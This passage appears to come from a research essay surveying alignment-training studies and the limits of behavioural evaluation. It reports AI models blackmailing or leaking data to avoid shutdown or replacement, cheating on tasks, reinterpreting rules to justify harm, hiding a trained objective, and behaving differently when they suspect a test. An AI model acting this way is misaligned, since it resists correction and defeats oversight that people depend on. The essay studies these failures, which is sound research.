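The second and third rows are the best evidence that reasons matter. In both datasets, the assistant always declines. The researchers created the version with reasoning by adding instructions about ethics and transparency when they generated the responses, then removing them before training. Cutting all the datasets to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

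The advice data matched the largest honeypot set with about 28 times fewer tokens. Both datasets contain reasons, so this figure doesn't measure the advantage of explaining reasons over demonstrating actions. The datasets differ in who faces the dilemma and in how much work went into the responses. For the advice data, Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Advice about dilemmas therefore did little by itself, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

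Training on honeypot-like data and training on advice data look equally good on the honeypots. Their results differed on an automated alignment assessment that covers a much wider range of situations. There, the honeypot-like data did not reduce misbehaviour, while the advice data produced the best overall score of the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmails anyone, but it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The two models also differ in many other ways.

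The honeypot data have the same problem as the preference pairs in which the honest answer is always the longer one, because a narrow rule, "decline the bait in a scenario like this", fits them as well as any broader principle does. Such a rule is a less plausible explanation for the advice data, because they contain no honeypots and no agents.

The transfer still has more than one possible explanation. After the advice training, the model's written reasoning in the blackmail scenario lists five courses of action and weighs each before the model chooses to comply with the shutdown. A habit of listing alternatives could reduce blackmail even if the policy's preferences among them stayed the same. One could test this by making the policy choose without writing any reasoning first.

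### Reading the principle before the examples

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs. In the blackmail scenario, this reduced the rate of misbehavior from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

They name memorization as a key risk of this method, since a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. As evidence against this, they report that models with better factual recall of the constitution also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and conduct separately. Another result suggests that the models' learning was incomplete. Models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap remained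 even in Claude Opus 4.5.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training a model on documents about its specification. They wrote two specifications for a model with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other by a preference for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on identical chats expressing the cheese preferences.

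The first model then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

This is direct evidence that demonstrations don't specify the reason for the behavior they show. The two policies were trained on the same examples but developed different general preferences, so nobody could have worked out either policy's values from the cheese data. However, the documents named the value, so the policies did not have to discover it themselves. The chats seem to have made the model act on a value it had read about.

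The same method worked on a more realistic problem. Li and colleagues used honeypots in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent this. They trained two Qwen models only on short conversations. These are the average rates of misbehaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
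| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result, though this saving does not count the documents' 41 million tokens. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also reached a rate near zero without any documents, so a model can behave well on this test without reading the principles first.

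To study what a specification should contain, Li and colleagues then expanded five rules with either explanations of the values behind them or detailed subrules of the same total length. Both versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the five rules alone. The explanations were better at preventing what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% to 12% with subrules and to 2% with explanations.

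### Five rules with three justifications

Reasons might also help a policy to keep its rules when later training pushes against them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this in November 2026 with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, which were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses and favour America. The constitutions differ in how they justify the rules:

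- The bare constitution gives no reasons.
- The assigned constitution tells the model to follow the rules because its constitution contains them.
- The value-grounded constitution derives the other four rules from the one about America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

After training on documents, demonstrations and rewards, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, in line with their constitutions. When asked why, the assigned model cited its constitution, while the value-grounded model cited benefits to America.

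Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules. One experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models with constitutions reached 60% at that point and had caught up by step 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the figure to 65%.

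None of the three constitutions held up consistently better than the others. The assigned model gave fewer harmful answers in one variant of the experiment, but not in other variants. The rule against harm may not have caused the delay, because a model whose constitution lacked that rule was delayed about as much.

The second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks and covered only the assigned and value-grounded models. Both learned to cheat, and the difference between them was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Some effects of the earlier training remained. On short written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how many grateful phrases it contains, the two models still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

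The models' written reasoning suggests that they retained their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers to the maths problems, the models with constitutions first argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. The rate was about the same for each of the three constitutions. Li and colleagues had found that explanations reduce this kind of reinterpretation, but they did not reward their models for misbehaving.

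Later training also provided evidence about whether the value-grounded model had one value or five separate rules. It often weakened the model's preference for America, but the preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. If the model had derived its cheese preference from its preference for America, the two should have weakened together. The model's ability to cite American interests when asked for a reason is therefore weak evidence that those interests produced its choices.

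The experiment is a limited test of whether reasons help. It used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution. The value-grounded reasons are also peculiar because they present avoiding harm as a means to national advantage. Reasons based on concern for the people who would be hurt, which the advice data presumably often included, might have longer-lasting effects.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

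Fine-tuning a policy on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash's reward model showed a closely related effect, as its preference for harmful medical advice extended to advice about careers and relationships.

This might happen because the general rule has a shorter description. "Give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and both rules fit the training data equally well if the data contain only medical questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues similarly argue that the general solution is easier to learn because it is more efficient, meaning it fits the data with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable, meaning it still fits after small disturbances to them. The local learning coefficient measures something close to this kind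 of stability.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to steer training towards a narrow solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the narrow solution being hard to reach, although other methods might find it. They could also predict a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from its activations on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning. Where the misbehaviour appears therefore depends partly on the starting model.

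A policy can learn a narrow rule when the data contradict the broad one. In the maths experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, every harmful request appeared both as a maths problem, which the model was rewarded for answering, and in plain form, which it was penalized for answering. The original gpt-oss-20b learned to answer the maths versions but still refused nearly all of the plain ones. The plain requests served the same purpose as conflict pairs do for a reward model.

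"General misalignment" may also be too simple a description of what the policies learn. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways, which a single internal switch from good to bad would not easily produce.

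*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly.

### Exploiting biases that training left out

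In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a policy to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and a simpler training method.

The researchers first trained the model on documents describing 52 biases, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places. They then used DPO on pairs covering 46 of the biases, in which the preferred response exploited more biases than the other. They held out five others by removing any data in which one of those five applied or appeared.

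After DPO, the policy also exploited the five held-out biases more often. Learning 46 separate habits would not have produced this increase, but learning a rule such as "do what reward models like" would, because the model had already learned from the documents what reward models like. As in the cheese experiment, the policy combined a general aim with facts it had read, so the result does not show that it could have found the held-out biases from examples alone.

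When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-reward responses, the behaviour generalized less well to the held-out biases than it did with DPO. One possible reason is that DPO also trains the model away from rejected responses, so fewer rules fit the training data.

They then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that was active both when the policy exploited several quite different biases and on the documents that described those biases. They take this as a sign of a common mechanism. The evidence is suggestive, but the feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical text. They report no test of whether changing the feature changes the policy's behaviour, so it could be detecting biased text without causing it.

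A final round of training taught the policy to hide its objective. Before that training, automated questioning could get the policy to talk about reward-model biases. Afterwards, the policy almost never talked about them, even when the questioner already knew the objective, so asking a policy about its values can't replace examining it.

### When a policy suspects a test

Behavioural evidence is weaker if a policy can tell a test from real use. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

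Anthropic has measured how common awareness of being tested is in Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools to review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model rated how strongly the internal evidence linked this awareness to a choice Claude made. The evidence pointed to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures do not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

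In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts an agent to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment, and the post describes it as very tentative.

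Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. This fits the Fable result, since the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

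Comparing two versions of one policy is safer than relying on a single misbehavior rate, but only if training did not change how well the policy recognizes tests. Training on thousands of transcripts about honeypots could teach a policy what a honeypot looks like. The policy could then learn to behave well when a situation looks like a test, which would lower its misbehavior rate on honeypots with little improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues saw this pattern, but a policy that had learned a narrow rule without suspecting a test would also produce it.

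### A codelength comparison between trained versions

These experiments show that training on reasons or principles can change how a policy behaves in new situations. They do not establish whether the policy has one internal value, a separate rule for each kind of situation, or a way of recognizing scenarios that resemble its training data. The reuse measure proposed for reward models could help distinguish these possibilities. The test below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

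The cheese models are a good place to start because their demonstrations were identical. A researcher would write 1,000 pairs of products from other domains, such as transport and clothing, so that the cheaper product is the American one in exactly half of them. Both policies would read the same texts. The researcher would train a probe on each policy's vectors to pick out the preferred cheese, then measure how many bits this saves in coding two sets of labels for the new pairs:

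| Bits saved by training on cheese first | Affordability documents | America documents | Base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels marking the cheaper product | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| Labels marking the American product | 20 | 150 | 20 |

This pattern would suggest that each policy represents its cheese preferences in terms of its own value. If every entry were about 20, the general preferences seen in behaviour would probably depend on something other than the direction that separates the cheeses. If the savings were just as large in the base model, they would have come from pretraining.

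Accuracy on the cheeses themselves would reveal very little. Khursheed and colleagues, who used the same cheeses, describe six preferred ones and six others. A probe could probably memorize any of the 924 ways to divide twelve cheeses into two labelled groups of six. Selectivity would then be close to zero even in a policy with a perfectly general value, so the evidence has to come from new products.

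The three constitutions allow a similar comparison. If the value-grounded model's rules are linked to America, a probe trained on choices between companies should save more bits on cheese labels in that model than in the bare-rules model. The listed cheeses are more common in America, so the original gpt-oss-20b would probably also show some saving, which the researcher should subtract. Repeating the measurement after the reward for misbehaviour would show whether the link had weakened or had never been there.

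For the honeypots, the most informative comparison is between the policies trained on 30 million tokens with and without ethical reasoning. The first domain could be dilemmas that users bring to the assistant, and the second could be agents with access to tools, with labels marking the acceptable action. Reuse should be greater in the policy trained with ethical reasoning if that reasoning gave it a common feature for both domains.

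This comparison needs some precautions that a reward model does not require:

- The researcher has to choose the layer and position of the vectors in advance, or report several.
- Both policies should read texts written by a different model, with no reasoning in them. Otherwise a policy that writes about ethics before acting would supply the probe with words that reveal the answer.
- Situations that look like tests should be equally common under both labels. Some should offer an agent an action that looks like bait but is legitimate, such as reporting a colleague's misconduct to a manager who has asked for such reports.

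The researcher could also measure codelength in the base model before fine-tuning to see whether price or nationality was more extractable, and so which value the cheese data might have taught without any documents. To test whether the policy acts on a common feature, the researcher would have to steer along the feature's direction and check that this changes choices between unfamiliar products but not unrelated choices.
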